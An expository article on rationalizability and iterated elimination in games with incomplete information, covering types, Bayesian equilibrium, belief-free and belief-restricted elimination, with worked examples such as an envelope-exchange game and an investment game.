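# Iterated elimination and rationalizability in games with incomplete information

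## Games in which players do not know all the payoffs

Iterated elimination is a way of predicting what people will do when the result of each person's choice depends on the choices of others. It first eliminates the actions that no sensible player would take, whatever she expected her rivals to do. It then eliminates the actions that would make sense only if some rival took an action already eliminated, and repeats this step until no more can be eliminated. Game theorists call the surviving actions *rationalizable*. Sometimes only one action survives for each player and the prediction is exact, but in other games many survive.

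Iterated elimination is easiest to follow when all players know each other's payoffs. But bidders at an auction rarely know what the object is worth to the other bidders, and firms rarely know their competitors' costs. Such games have *incomplete information*. A player has to work out what a rival would do if his costs were high and if they were low, and she also has to consider what he believes about her.

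### What the players know

A simultaneous-move game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices. When a player does not know all the payoffs, we model this by letting the payoffs also depend on a *payoff parameter* θ. Player i's payoff is then uᵢ(θ, a), where a is the combination of actions.

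The textbook *Game Theory* (Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito, 2025) splits θ into pieces θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Player 1 knows θ₁, player 2 knows θ₂, and these pieces are the players' *private information*. Nobody knows θ₀, the *residual uncertainty* that would remain even if all the players could credibly tell each other everything they knew.

Suppose several firms each choose how much to produce. The market price is θ₀ minus total output, or zero if that is negative, so θ₀ measures the strength of demand. Each firm knows its own cost, but none knows θ₀. Each firm also receives a noisy estimate of θ₀ from its marketing department. This estimate matters because it is evidence about demand and about the competitors' estimates, even though it does not affect the profit from any given combination of outputs.

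A game has *private values* if each player's payoff depends on no piece of θ but her own, and *interdependent values* otherwise. In both cases, all the players know which values of θ are possible. Even an analyst who knew the true value would have to keep the others in the model, because a player who does not know her rival's cost must consider how he would act at every cost he might have.

### Conjectures, best replies and dominance

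Before returning to unknown payoffs, we consider the game below, from the same textbook, in which both players know all the payoffs. Row chooses a row and Column chooses a column. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 2 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |

A *conjecture* is a player's joint probability distribution over her rivals' actions and whatever else she does not know. A *best reply* to a conjecture is an action that maximizes her expected payoff under it. If Row gives Left a probability of 0.6 and Center 0.4, then Top earns her 1.8 on average, Middle 1.2 and Bottom 1, so Top is her best reply.

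An action is *strictly dominated* if another action, or a random mixture of actions, gives the player a higher expected payoff in every case still considered possible. Left strictly dominates Right for Column because Left gives him 2, 2 or 1, while Right always gives him 0.

A mixture of strategies can dominate a strategy that no single strategy dominates. Suppose Row has ruled out Right. Bottom now gives her 1 for certain. Top does not dominate Bottom, because Top gives 0 against Center, and Middle does not dominate it either, because Middle gives 0 against Left. But a fair coin toss between Top and Middle gives 1.5 on average against either column, so the coin toss dominates Bottom. Row never needs to toss a coin, because whatever her conjecture, either Top or Middle does at least as well as the mixture. The mixture proves that Bottom is never her best choice without the need to check her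 possible conjectures one at a time.

### Rationalizability with known payoffs

The standard prediction in game theory is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best reply to what the others actually do. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, argued that rationality alone does not require players to end up in one. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asked what one can infer about the outcome from the players' rationality and information. Both proposed a procedure that repeatedly deletes every action that is not a best reply to at least one conjecture about the other players' remaining actions.

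In the game above, the first round removes only Right. Row keeps Bottom because it is her best reply if she expects Right. Round two removes Bottom, since Row can no longer expect Right. Center was worth choosing only against Bottom, so Column drops it in round three. Column now has only Left, and Row's only best reply to Left is Top, so round four removes Middle. The prediction is Top and Left.

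Each round requires a further assumption about what the players believe. Column needs only to be rational to reject Right. Row rejects Bottom because she believes that Column is rational. To reject Middle, she must also believe that Column believes that she believes that he is rational. If this chain continues without limit, the players have *common belief in rationality*, and the rationalizable actions are exactly those consistent with it and with the players being rational. The later paper *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* describes rationalizability as the consequence of assuming common knowledge of the game and of the players' rationality "(and nothing more)".

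The process has to stop when there are finitely many actions. Every round that changes anything removes at least one action, and each player always keeps at least one. Two players with three actions each can therefore go through at most four such rounds, and elimination in this game takes all four.

Elimination can also stop early. Battigalli and colleagues describe two friends, Rowena and Colin, who want to attend a concert together. She prefers Bach to Stravinsky, and he prefers the reverse. Elimination removes a third concert, Chopin, which he hates and she would not enjoy enough on her own, but nothing else. Rowena may go to the Bach concert because she expects Colin there, while Colin goes to the Stravinsky concert because he expects her. Both choices are rationalizable, even though each friend has guessed wrong and the pair of choices is not a Nash equilibrium.

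### Why "never a best reply" means "strictly dominated"

Textbooks often present a different procedure, which deletes all strictly dominated actions, then any that become dominated in the smaller game, and so on. In finite games the two procedures give the same result if conjectures may be correlated, a condition explained below.

If a mixture of actions beats a given action in every case, it also beats it on average, whatever probabilities a player attaches to the cases, so a strictly dominated action is never a best reply. The converse, that every action that is never a best reply is strictly dominated, takes a little geometry to prove. Battigalli and colleagues credit it to Abraham Wald and to Pearce.

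Once Row has ruled out Right, each of her actions can be plotted as a point (x, y), where x is its payoff against Left and y is its payoff against Center. Top is at (3, 0), Middle at (0, 3) and Bottom at (1, 1). Her random mixtures fill in the triangle between them. If she assigns probability p to Left, her expected payoff from a point (x, y) is px + (1 − p)y. Her best replies are the points where the highest line of equal expected payoff touches the triangle.

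An action that no mixture dominates lies on the upper-right edge of the figure, because no point of the figure is both above it and to its right. The figure is convex, meaning that it has no dents, so a straight line can be drawn through that point with the whole figure on one side. The two weights that define the line cannot be negative, because the point is on the upper-right edge. Scaled to add up to one, they are probabilities, and they form a conjecture to which the action is a best reply. Bottom is dominated, since it is the lower-left corner of the triangle and the coin toss between Top and Middle, at (1.5, 1.5), lies above it and to its right. The same argument holds with more columns, each of which adds a dimension to the figure.

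When a player has several rivals, the argument yields a probability for each combination of their actions. These probabilities need not treat the rivals' choices as independent. For example, a player may hold a correlated conjecture because she thinks her two rivals have read the same forecast, even if she doesn't suspect them of colluding. Requiring independence rules out some conjectures, so elimination can remove more actions. With a single rival, the requirement makes no difference. The original 1984 definitions required independence, while Battigalli and colleagues treat the correlated version as more basic.

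In a finite game, the argument for a single round extends to every round. Dominance in a later round compares an action only with other surviving actions, whereas a best reply must do at least as well as every action the player originally had. The two comparisons still give the same result, because every conjecture has a best reply and the best replies to conjectures that are still allowed always survive. The order of deletion does not matter either, so an analyst who removes only some of the dominated actions in each round reaches the same final set.

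In infinite games, Pearce's and Bernheim's elimination procedures can give different results. Apt's *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* gives an example in which two firms with no costs may charge any price above 0 and up to 100. The cheaper firm serves the whole market, and the firms split it if they tie. The only price that is ever a best reply is 50, the monopoly price. No best reply exists against a rival who charges 50 or less, because a firm can always do better by undercutting by a smaller amount. The first round therefore eliminates every price except 50. Pearce's procedure then compares 50 only with the surviving prices, so it keeps 50. Bernheim's compares it with all the original prices and eliminates it too, because 49 earns more against a rival who charges 50. Apt shows that the two procedures agree whenever every belief in the original game has a best reply, as in all finite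 games and well-behaved infinite ones.

### Types, and beliefs about beliefs

When payoffs are uncertain, Column's best reply depends on what he believes about the payoff parameter θ. Row's best reply then depends on what she believes about his belief, his depends on what he believes about hers, and this continues indefinitely. A player's *belief hierarchy* is the full sequence of that player's beliefs. First-order beliefs are about θ, second-order beliefs are jointly about θ and the rivals' first-order beliefs, and so on.

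Writing out such a hierarchy directly becomes impractical after a few levels. In papers of 1967–68, John Harsanyi avoided this problem by giving each player a set of possible *types*. A type specifies what the player privately knows and the probabilities she assigns to her rivals' types and to anything else she doesn't know. Since each rival type also includes such probabilities, the entire hierarchy follows from this description.

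This small example is from Battigalli and colleagues, with new labels. The payoff parameter is either high or low, and only Row knows which. Column's type is either bullish or bearish. Each cell below gives Row's probability first and Column's second.

| | Column is bullish | Column is bearish |
|---|---|---|
| **Parameter high** | 1/4, 3/8 | 1/4, 1/6 |
| **Parameter low** | 1/4, 1/8 | 1/4, 1/3 |

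Column knows his own type, so he uses only his own probabilities in that type's column. His first-order belief that the parameter is high is therefore 3/8 divided by (3/8 + 1/8), or 3/4, if he is bullish, and 1/6 divided by (1/6 + 1/3), or 1/3, if he is bearish. Row is certain of the parameter, so she uses only the line for that parameter, and on either line Column's two types are equally likely. Her second-order belief is therefore an even chance that he assigns probability 3/4 to "high" and an even chance that he assigns it 1/3. Column also has second-order beliefs. For example, the bullish type assigns probability 3/4 to the event that the parameter is high and Row is certain of it. At the third level, both of Column's types are certain that Row considers the two types equally likely.

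In a card game, chance first draws a cell of the table and each player then learns part of the result. There is usually no such draw behind a rival's cost or taste, and Battigalli and colleagues call that earlier stage a useful theoretical fiction. The analysis of what a type will do depends only on the beliefs that type ends up with, so Row's and Column's numbers in the table can differ. A *common prior*, in which the two sets of numbers coincide, is a natural assumption about a shuffled deck but a much less obvious one about a competitor's costs. Including the earlier stage can still affect the analysis, because elimination can give different results depending on whether the players plan before or after learning their types.

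### Bayesian equilibrium

A *Bayesian equilibrium* is a rule for each player that assigns an action to each of her types, where each action is a best reply to the others' actual rules. If σⱼ is player j's rule, type tᵢ of player i chooses the action aᵢ that maximizes

Σ p(θ₀, t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(θ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ)),

where t₋ᵢ stands for the rivals' types and the sum runs over everything that type tᵢ does not know. To see the definition at work, add payoffs to the example.

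| | High: Left | High: Right | Low: Left | Low: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

When the parameter is high, Up is better for Row whatever Column does, so she chooses Up, and Column earns 1 from Right and 0 from Left. When the parameter is low, Column earns 1 from Left and 0 from Right, whatever Row does. The bullish type therefore expects 3/4 from Right and 1/4 from Left and chooses Right, while the bearish type expects 2/3 from Left and 1/3 from Right and chooses Left. When the parameter is low, Row faces Left and Right with equal probability. Up then earns her 1/2 and Down earns her 1, so she chooses Down.

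Row need not know what Column will do in this equilibrium, because she does not know his type, but she must know his *rule*, which is to go Right if bullish and Left if bearish. Unlike rationalizability, Bayesian equilibrium assumes that players' conjectures about their rivals' rules are correct. This assumption adds little here, because each step of the calculation could have rested on rationality and on beliefs about rationality. It matters much more in the concert game. If Rowena and Colin have one type each, knowing the other's rule means knowing where the other will be, so they cannot miss each other by mistake.

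However, the extra assumption that players correctly conjecture each other's rules for choosing actions excludes no rationalizable combination of actions unless the analyst also commits to particular beliefs. Suppose Rowena and Colin each have a Bach type and a Stravinsky type. Each type goes to the concert it is named after, certain that the other player is of the same type. Every type is choosing a best reply, and both players are right about the rules. But when a Bach Rowena faces a Stravinsky Colin, they go to different concerts because each is mistaken about the other's type. Battigalli and colleagues prove that in finite games a combination of actions is rationalizable exactly when it occurs in a Bayesian equilibrium for some choice of types, as long as the players need not share a prior. The same holds when payoffs are uncertain.

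## How each round removes actions for each type

A Bayesian equilibrium depends on a full list of types and on the probabilities each type assigns to the others. An analyst studying a market or an auction seldom knows these probabilities. Battigalli (2003), in *Rationalizability in infinite, dynamic games with incomplete information*, objected that the choice of types has little to do with the technologies and tastes in the problem, yet can change the predicted outcome. He proposed an elimination procedure that needs only the payoff functions and the possible values of the payoff parameter. Players may hold any beliefs about that parameter.

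### Deleting pairs of private information and action

Because beliefs are unrestricted, all types of player i with the same private information θᵢ have the same actions open to them, and the analyst can treat them together. Each round applies to pairs (θᵢ, aᵢ), such as "high cost, large output". Deleting this pair means concluding that a high-cost firm would not choose a large output. A low-cost firm might still choose it, and the firm's cost might still be high. No round deletes a value of θᵢ itself, because reasoning about what firms would do cannot change their costs.

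The procedure starts with all pairs (θᵢ, aᵢ) of a player's private information and action. In each round, the analyst checks whether each remaining pair has a conjecture that makes aᵢ a best reply for a player who knows θᵢ. The conjecture covers the residual uncertainty θ₀ and the rivals' private information and actions. It must give probability zero to every rival pair deleted in an earlier round. If no such conjecture exists, the analyst deletes the pair.

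To state this formally, let C be the collection of remaining pairs, and let C₋ᵢ be the combinations of remaining pairs for player i's rivals. Battigalli and colleagues define an operator ρ that turns C into the collection left after one more round. A pair (θᵢ, aᵢ) belongs to ρᵢ(C) if there is a conjecture μ, with all its probability on Θ₀ × C₋ᵢ, for which aᵢ maximizes

Σ μ(θ₀, θ₋ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(θ₀, θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

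The sum runs over everything player i does not know, so θᵢ appears in the payoff but not in μ. The set Θ₀ of possible values of θ₀ stays the same in every round. No player chooses θ₀ or acts on knowledge of it, so strategic reasoning cannot rule out any of its values.

Applying ρ to the set of all pairs gives the result of round one, applying it again gives the result of round two, and so on. Removing rival pairs leaves a player with fewer possible conjectures, so if no conjecture supports a pair in one round, none will in later rounds. The rationalizable pairs are those that survive every round. If the payoff functions and the possible parameter values are common knowledge, the rounds correspond to assumptions about the players as follows.

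| Assumption about the players | Remaining pairs |
|---|---|
| All players are rational | ρ (round 1) |
| They also believe that all players are rational | ρ² (round 2) |
| They also believe that all players believe this | ρ³ (round 3) |
| K layers of such belief | ρ to the power K + 1 |
| Common belief in rationality | pairs that survive every round |

"Believe" here means "assign probability 1 to". A player with even slight doubts about her rival's rationality could still assign positive probability to his deleted pairs.

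### One player knows the payoff matrix

Battigalli and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a game that has two possible payoff matrices, called A and B below. Row knows which one applies and Column does not. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | A: Left | A: Right | B: Left | B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 |

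In matrix A, Top earns Row 1 more than Bottom whatever Column does, so round one deletes the pair (A, Bottom). In matrix B, Top is best if her conjecture gives Left a probability above 1/3, and Bottom is best if the probability is lower, so both pairs with B remain.

Column also keeps both actions in round one. Left earns him 1 more than Right if the matrix is A and Row chooses Bottom, and 1 less in the other three cases. Left is therefore a best reply if he gives the combination of A and Bottom a probability of at least 1/2. In round two he believes that Row is rational, which rules out that combination. Right is better in every remaining case, so round two eliminates Left.

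Row believes that Column has reasoned this way, so she expects Right. In matrix B, Top then earns her 0 and Bottom earns her 1, so round three deletes (B, Top). The final prediction is that Column chooses Right, while Row chooses Top in A and Bottom in B. A procedure that deleted whole actions could not express this result, because Bottom is irrational for Row in A but is her only rationalizable action in B.

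This argument did not use Column's beliefs about which matrix applies, but the matrix that does *not* apply still affects it. If B applied and both players knew it, Column would choose Right without thinking about Row, and two rounds would solve the game. When Column considers A possible, he needs to believe that Row would act rationally in A, and Row needs to believe that Column believes this, even if the matrix is in fact B.

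### Exchanging envelopes

In a second game from the same textbook, two players each receive an envelope containing a prize in thousands of euros, which can be any whole number from 1 to K. The two prizes may be equal. Each player sees only her own prize, and both then decide simultaneously whether to offer an exchange. The exchange takes place only if both offer. A player who offers pays a small fee of ε thousand euros, where ε is less than 1, whether or not the exchange takes place.

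A player who keeps her envelope is sure of her own prize, so she should offer only if she might receive a larger one. For K = 3, the table shows the largest prize each player could end up with by offering, given the rival pairs that remain at the start of each round.

| Own prize | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 3 − ε | already deleted | already deleted |
| **2** | 3 − ε | 2 − ε | already deleted |
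| **1** | 3 − ε | 2 − ε | 1 − ε |

In round one, a player with prize 3 cannot gain from any exchange and would lose the fee, so she never offers. A player with prize 1 or 2 might still offer, because she might expect her rival to have prize 3 and to offer it.

Round two rules out that conjecture. A rational rival with prize 3 keeps the prize, so any rival who offers has prize 1 or 2. A player with prize 2 can then get at most 2 − ε by offering, so she stops offering too. A player with prize 1 can still hope for 2 − ε, which is more than 1, until she concludes in round three that a rival with prize 2 would not offer either. Only another player with prize 1 might still offer, and exchanging with him would leave her with 1 − ε, so nobody offers, whatever the prizes are.

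Elimination limits a player's beliefs about what her rival would do with each prize, but not her beliefs about which prize he has. A player with prize 1 may therefore be certain that her rival has prize 3, but she still keeps her envelope because she is also certain that he would not give up a 3.

The argument works for any number of prizes K. Once players with prizes above m have stopped offering, a player with prize m can receive at most m, minus the fee, so she stops in the next round. Players with the next lower prize stop in each round, until those with prize 1 stop in round K. With a hundred possible prizes, a player with prize 1 needs 99 layers of belief in rationality to rule out offering, which makes such betting games useful for experiments on how many rounds of elimination people carry out.

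Battigalli's version of this game has a continuous range of values. Two artists meet at a fair in the morning and decide whether to propose exchanging the works they will make that afternoon. Each work is worth its maker's ability, a number from 0 to 1 that only the maker knows, and proposing carries a fee of ε. After k rounds, only artists with ability of at most 1 − kε might still propose. If the fee is 0.3, this limit falls to 0.7, then 0.4, then 0.1, and the fourth round removes all remaining proposals. With a fee of 0.01, removing all proposals takes 101 rounds. A smaller fee leaves the final prediction the same, but players need many more layers of belief to reach it.

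With no fee, elimination removes nothing in the envelope game. A player with any prize, even the top one, risks nothing by offering to trade if she is certain that her rival will decline, so offering is a best reply to that conjecture. Battigalli obtains a similar refusal to trade without a fee, for finitely many abilities, by adding the weak restriction that each player assigns positive probability to her rival having the lowest ability and proposing. Proposing is then risky for every player with a higher ability.

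### Properties of the surviving pairs

Battigalli and colleagues prove several general results about this procedure for all finite games, and for infinite games whose parameter and action sets are closed and bounded and whose payoffs are continuous.

Every value of θᵢ keeps at least one action. In a finite game, as with known payoffs, this is because every conjecture has a best reply. In an infinite game, the closed and bounded sets ensure that at least one action survives infinitely many rounds. Common belief in rationality therefore never restricts what a player believes about her rivals' private information. Whatever probabilities she assigns to their costs or prizes, she can complete the conjecture by pairing each cost or prize with an action that survives.

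The surviving set is also the largest fixed point of ρ, meaning the largest set from which another round removes nothing. A whole collection of pairs survives if every action in it is a best reply to a conjecture that uses only pairs from that collection. An analyst can therefore show that an action is rationalizable without running any rounds, by finding such a collection that contains it. In the envelope game without a fee, the collection of all pairs qualifies, since offering and declining are both best replies to a rival who declines.

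As with known payoffs, elimination gives the same result as iterated dominance, but here dominance is conditional on private information. A player who knows θᵢ compares her actions only at that θᵢ, but a dominating mixture must do better than the action it eliminates for every value of θ₀ and every remaining combination of rivals' private information and actions. After every round, the dominance procedure leaves the same pairs as ρ.

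The geometric argument for games with known payoffs also proves this result, with one coordinate for each combination of θ₀ and remaining rival pairs. In the two-matrix game, Column's actions have four coordinates at first, one for each of Row's pairs. Round one deletes (A, Bottom), leaving (A, Top), (B, Top) and (B, Bottom). On these coordinates, Left is (0, 0, 1) and Right is (1, 1, 2), so Right is better on all three. In larger finite games, computers can run the same test by linear programming.

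The equivalence depends on players assigning probabilities to what they do not know. *Possibilistic Beliefs and Higher-Level Rationality* (Chen, Micali and Pass, 2014) studies players who only classify cases as possible or impossible. A player is rational if, for each alternative action, she considers at least one case possible in which her own choice does at least as well. The paper proves that k levels of this rationality correspond to k rounds of deletion in which an action is removed only if another single action, not a random mixture, dominates it. This can make the prediction much weaker. In the three-by-three game with known payoffs, which ordinary elimination solves in four rounds, this procedure would stop after the first round, because neither Top nor Middle dominates Bottom on its own.

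### When single-point conjectures are enough

Checking every probability distribution over parameters and actions is laborious. In many economic models, the analyst needs to check only *single-point conjectures*, in which the player is certain of one combination of parameter values and rivals' actions.

Checking only single-point conjectures does not work in every game. Suppose a player chooses a number and loses the square of its distance from an unknown number z. If z is either 0 or 10 and she thinks both are equally likely, her best choice is 5. No single-point conjecture supports 5, because if she were certain of z she would choose that value, 0 or 10. If z can be any number from 0 to 10, a single-point conjecture does support 5, because 5 is her best choice when she is certain that z is 5.

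Battigalli and colleagues call a game *nice* if it has the features that make the second case work. Each player chooses from a closed interval of numbers, payoffs are continuous, and the possible parameter values form a closed and bounded set without gaps. Payoffs must also be *strictly quasi-concave* in the player's own action, meaning that with everything else fixed, her payoff rises as her action increases to a single best action and falls beyond it.

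To see why single-point conjectures are enough, let z now stand for any combination of parameter values and rivals' actions that is still possible. Each z has one best action b(z), which changes continuously with z. Since the possible combinations have no gaps, the best actions fill an interval from a lowest value l to a highest value h. Every action in this interval is the best reply for a player who is certain of some z.

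For every z, the player's payoff peaks at or below h and falls beyond it, so h is better than any higher action. No conjecture, however uncertain, can make a higher action a best reply. Similarly, l dominates every action below it. Single-point conjectures therefore support exactly the same actions as all conjectures do. The remaining pairs again form a set without gaps, so the argument can be repeated in the next round. Random mixtures are unnecessary, since h or l alone dominates each action that the round deletes.

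Battigalli (2003) adapted this result from a 1984 theorem of Hervé Moulin. The result does not imply that players are certain of anything. The textbook says there is no good reason to assume they are, and uses single-point conjectures only to simplify the calculation. In a market model, for instance, the analyst can often find the highest and lowest surviving output for each cost by considering a firm's most optimistic and most pessimistic conjectures.

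### Belief-free rationalizability

*Belief Free Incomplete Information Games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2007) also studies rationalizability without specified beliefs, along with versions of equilibrium that do not depend on beliefs. Bergemann and Morris incorporated part of that work into *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness* (2017), which starts with types that have beliefs but uses only the *support* of each belief, the set of cases to which the type gives positive probability. A conjecture may change these probabilities in any way, as long as it gives no weight to a case that the type considers impossible.

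The support condition has no effect when each player knows her own piece of θ, there is no residual uncertainty, and every type considers all combinations of the rivals' pieces possible. In such games, including the envelope game, Bergemann and Morris delete the same pairs as Battigalli.

Bergemann and Morris use a game with n players to show when this kind of elimination leads to a single action. Each player knows a number θᵢ between 0 and 1, chooses an action aᵢ from the same range, and has as her best reply

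aᵢ = θᵢ + γ · (expected sum of aⱼ − θⱼ over all rivals j),

or the nearest number in the range if this falls outside it. Each player would like to match her own θᵢ, but adjusts for how far she expects the others to depart from theirs. At the start, no action can be more than 1 away from the player's own number. If every rival stays within a distance d of his, a best reply is at most |γ|(n − 1)d away from θᵢ. After k rounds, the distance is therefore at most (|γ|(n − 1))ᵏ.

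With three players and γ = 1/4, the bound halves in every round and is about 0.03 after five. It shrinks to zero as the rounds continue, so each player's only rationalizable action is aᵢ = θᵢ. But if players are so sensitive to what the others know and do that |γ|(n − 1) is 1 or more, the bound never tightens and every action survives.

Outside such games, the support condition can matter. In *Informational Robustness of Common Belief in Rationality*, Ziegler (2021) describes Bergemann and Morris's procedure as slightly stronger than Battigalli's. Ziegler calls Battigalli's version "belief-free rationalizability", but Bergemann and Morris use that name for their own version and call elimination without the support condition *ex post rationalizability*.

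An investment game shows the effect of the support condition. Two firms each decide whether to invest. A firm that does not invest earns nothing, and a firm that invests alone loses its cost. If both invest, both profit in a good state of the economy and both lose in a bad one. Suppose firm 1 considers both states possible but is certain that firm 2 has ruled out the good state. Under the support condition, firm 2 can only lose money by investing, so round one deletes investing for firm 2. Firm 1 then expects to be alone if it invests, so round two deletes investing for firm 1. Without the support condition, investing survives for both firms, because each may conjecture that the state is good and that the other will invest.

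Bergemann and Morris prove that investing survives for a firm exactly when the good state is a *common possibility* for it. This means that the firm considers the good state possible, considers it possible that the state is good and the other firm considers the good state possible, and so on without end. The size of the probabilities does not matter, so a firm that gives the good state one chance in a million may still invest. Bergemann and Morris justify this by supposing that players may receive further information unknown to the analyst. Such information could make an unlikely state seem almost certain, but it could not make a player believe in a state she has already ruled out.

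Their result for trade has the same form. Suppose any trade benefits exactly one of two players and agreeing to it carries a small cost. Agreeing survives elimination for a player if she considers it possible that she gains, considers it possible that she gains while the other player considers his own gain possible, and so on. The envelope game differs only in that equal prizes benefit neither player. There, this chain breaks at the top prize, because a player who has it knows she cannot gain. If neither player has any information about who would benefit, the chain never breaks. Both may then agree to trade, each expecting to gain, even though both know that one of them must lose.

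## How beliefs about the unknown parameters narrow the prediction

When beliefs are unrestricted, a firm may be certain that its competitor has the lowest possible cost, even if everyone in the industry knows that such costs are rare. Yet players often share some information about the payoff parameter. Two sellers may have seen the same statistics on what buyers will pay. A separating couple deciding who keeps the house may both know which of them values it more, but not by how much.

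Battigalli showed how elimination can use such information. The rounds are the same as before, but they allow only conjectures that satisfy commonly believed restrictions. In *Rationalization and Incomplete Information*, Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2003) call this procedure *Δ-rationalizability*, where Δ (delta) stands for the restrictions, and work out how the result relates to Bayesian equilibrium. The textbook by Battigalli and colleagues calls it *directed rationalizability* because the restrictions direct the result toward a subset of the outcomes.

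### The restricted operator

For each player i and each value of her private information θᵢ, the analyst specifies a non-empty set Δᵢ(θᵢ) of permitted conjectures. The operator ρΔ works like ρ, the operator of the unrestricted procedure, except that the conjecture supporting a pair (θᵢ, aᵢ) must belong to Δᵢ(θᵢ) in addition to ruling out every opponent's pair already deleted. If Δ permits every conjecture, ρΔ equals ρ.

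The set of permitted beliefs can depend on what the player knows. In the house example, the partner who values the house more is certain that the other's valuation is below her own, whatever her own is. A restriction can also allow players to disagree. Firms that compete on price may all think high costs are more likely than low ones without agreeing on how much more likely. Restrictions can apply to beliefs about behavior as well as parameters. In the envelope game without a fee, the analyst may assume that each player gives positive probability to her rival having the lowest prize and offering to exchange it.

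### From one round to three

Battigalli and colleagues change the payoffs in matrix B of the game in which only Row knows which matrix applies, but leave matrix A unchanged.

| | A: Left | A: Right | B: Left | B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without restrictions on beliefs, round one again deletes only (A, Bottom), but elimination then stops. In matrix B, Row may choose Top because she expects Left, or Bottom because she expects Right. Column may choose Left because he expects matrix B and Top, or Right because he expects matrix B and Bottom.

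Now suppose it is common belief that Column considers A more likely than B, so the probability p he gives to A is above 1/2. Round one still deletes only (A, Bottom). Column can justify Left at this stage by expecting Row to choose Bottom in A.

In round two he can no longer expect that, so the whole probability p goes to the pair (A, Top). Let q be the probability he gives to (B, Bottom), which leaves 1 − p − q for (B, Top). His expected payoffs are

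Right: p + q, which is at least p and therefore above 1/2;

Left: 1 − p − q, which is at most 1 − p and therefore below 1/2.

With p = 0.6, for example, Right gives Column at least 0.6 and Left gives at most 0.4, so round two deletes Left. Row now expects Right, so in matrix B she gets 0 from Top and 1 from Bottom, and round three deletes (B, Top). This leaves Column choosing Right and Row choosing Top in A and Bottom in B.

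Round two deletes Left because no permitted conjecture gives enough probability to the case where the matrix is B and Row chooses Top. Left still does better than Right in that case, so it is not strictly dominated in the ordinary sense. The restriction also has to be strict. If Column may consider the two matrices equally likely, he can be certain that Row would choose Top in both. Left and Right then have the same expected payoff, 1/2, so Left survives, and so does (B, Top).

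Assuming instead that Column considers B more likely removes nothing beyond round one. Rationality alone determines what Row does in A, so Column can infer a good deal about her action if he thinks A is likely. But her action in B depends on what she expects him to do, so if he thinks B is likely, he can still expect either Top or Bottom.

The third round of elimination depends on what Row believes about Column's belief. If Column considers A more likely but Row does not know this, she may still expect Left, so Top remains a sensible choice for her in B.

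### Tighter restrictions and contradictory ones

Tightening the restrictions never enlarges the surviving set. A looser restriction permits every conjecture that a tighter one does, so in round one it keeps every pair that the tighter one keeps. Players can then still form conjectures about all of those pairs in round two, and the same argument applies to every later round. An analyst who is unsure how much the players know can therefore assume little, because learning more about their beliefs may shrink the predicted set but cannot bring back an excluded action. Tightening can increase the number of rounds, as it did from one to three in the example.

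In a finite game, if a restriction concerns only beliefs about the parameters (the residual uncertainty θ₀ and the rivals' private information), every value of θᵢ keeps at least one action. This holds because, as in the unrestricted procedure, a player can complete any permitted belief about the parameters by pairing each value of a rival's private information with an action that survives for it.

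*Rationalizability and Monotonocity in Games with Incomplete Information* (2025) divides a player's conjecture into the same two parts. The *parameter belief* assigns probabilities to the rivals' parameter values, and the *choice belief* specifies one choice for each rival at each of those values. Together they determine the probability of every combination of rivals' choices.

Restrictions on rivals' behavior can conflict with iterated elimination. In the envelope game with a fee, elimination implies that nobody offers to exchange, so nothing survives if it is also common belief that a player with the lowest prize offers with positive probability. Players cannot satisfy this restriction and also have common belief in rationality, so the analyst gets no prediction about behavior and has to give up one of the two assumptions.

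Battigalli and Siniscalchi add that such a failure can be total. Suppose each of two players must give positive probability to every possible value of the other's private information. If any action of one player survives, the conjecture that justifies it must pair every value of the other's information with a surviving action. The same holds with the players reversed, so if one value has no surviving action, no value of either player's information has one.

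### One belief for each value of private information

The analyst can also fix a single distribution p(θ₀, θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) for each value of θᵢ, which is the opposite extreme from leaving beliefs unrestricted. Δᵢ(θᵢ) then contains exactly the conjectures that give these probabilities to the parameters, and it does not restrict beliefs about actions. This produces the simple Bayesian games used in most applications, in which a player's private information determines her whole type. In an auction, for example, a bidder's valuation determines her belief about the other bidders' valuations.

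Elimination can show whether the exact probabilities matter. In the matrix game, fixing p at 0.6 gives the same prediction as requiring only that p be above 1/2, so an analyst who is confident that p is above 1/2 need not estimate its exact value. If p is 0.4, elimination removes only (A, Bottom), and there are two Bayesian equilibria without random choices. In one, Column chooses Left and Row chooses Top in both matrices. In the other, Column chooses Right, and Row chooses Top in A and Bottom in B.

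Battigalli and colleagues find it reasonable to assume a single commonly known belief when chance draws each player from a large population and everyone knows how costs or tastes are distributed in it. Without such statistics, the assumption is much stronger than it looks. Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out that if a player has no private information, the assumption makes his entire belief hierarchy common knowledge. In equilibrium, the players also know what each of them would do at every value of his private information, so they have little of the uncertainty about rivals' behavior that real bidders or firms may face.

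### Equilibria across all type descriptions

A more cautious analyst could look for the Bayesian equilibria of every type description that satisfies the restrictions. There are infinitely many such descriptions, but elimination finds the combinations that occur in these equilibria directly, as it does without restrictions. In a finite game with restrictions on beliefs about the parameters, a combination of private information and actions survives elimination exactly when it occurs in a Bayesian equilibrium for some type description that satisfies the restrictions. Battigalli and Siniscalchi also allow restrictions on behavior, as long as these leave at least one action for every value of each player's private information.

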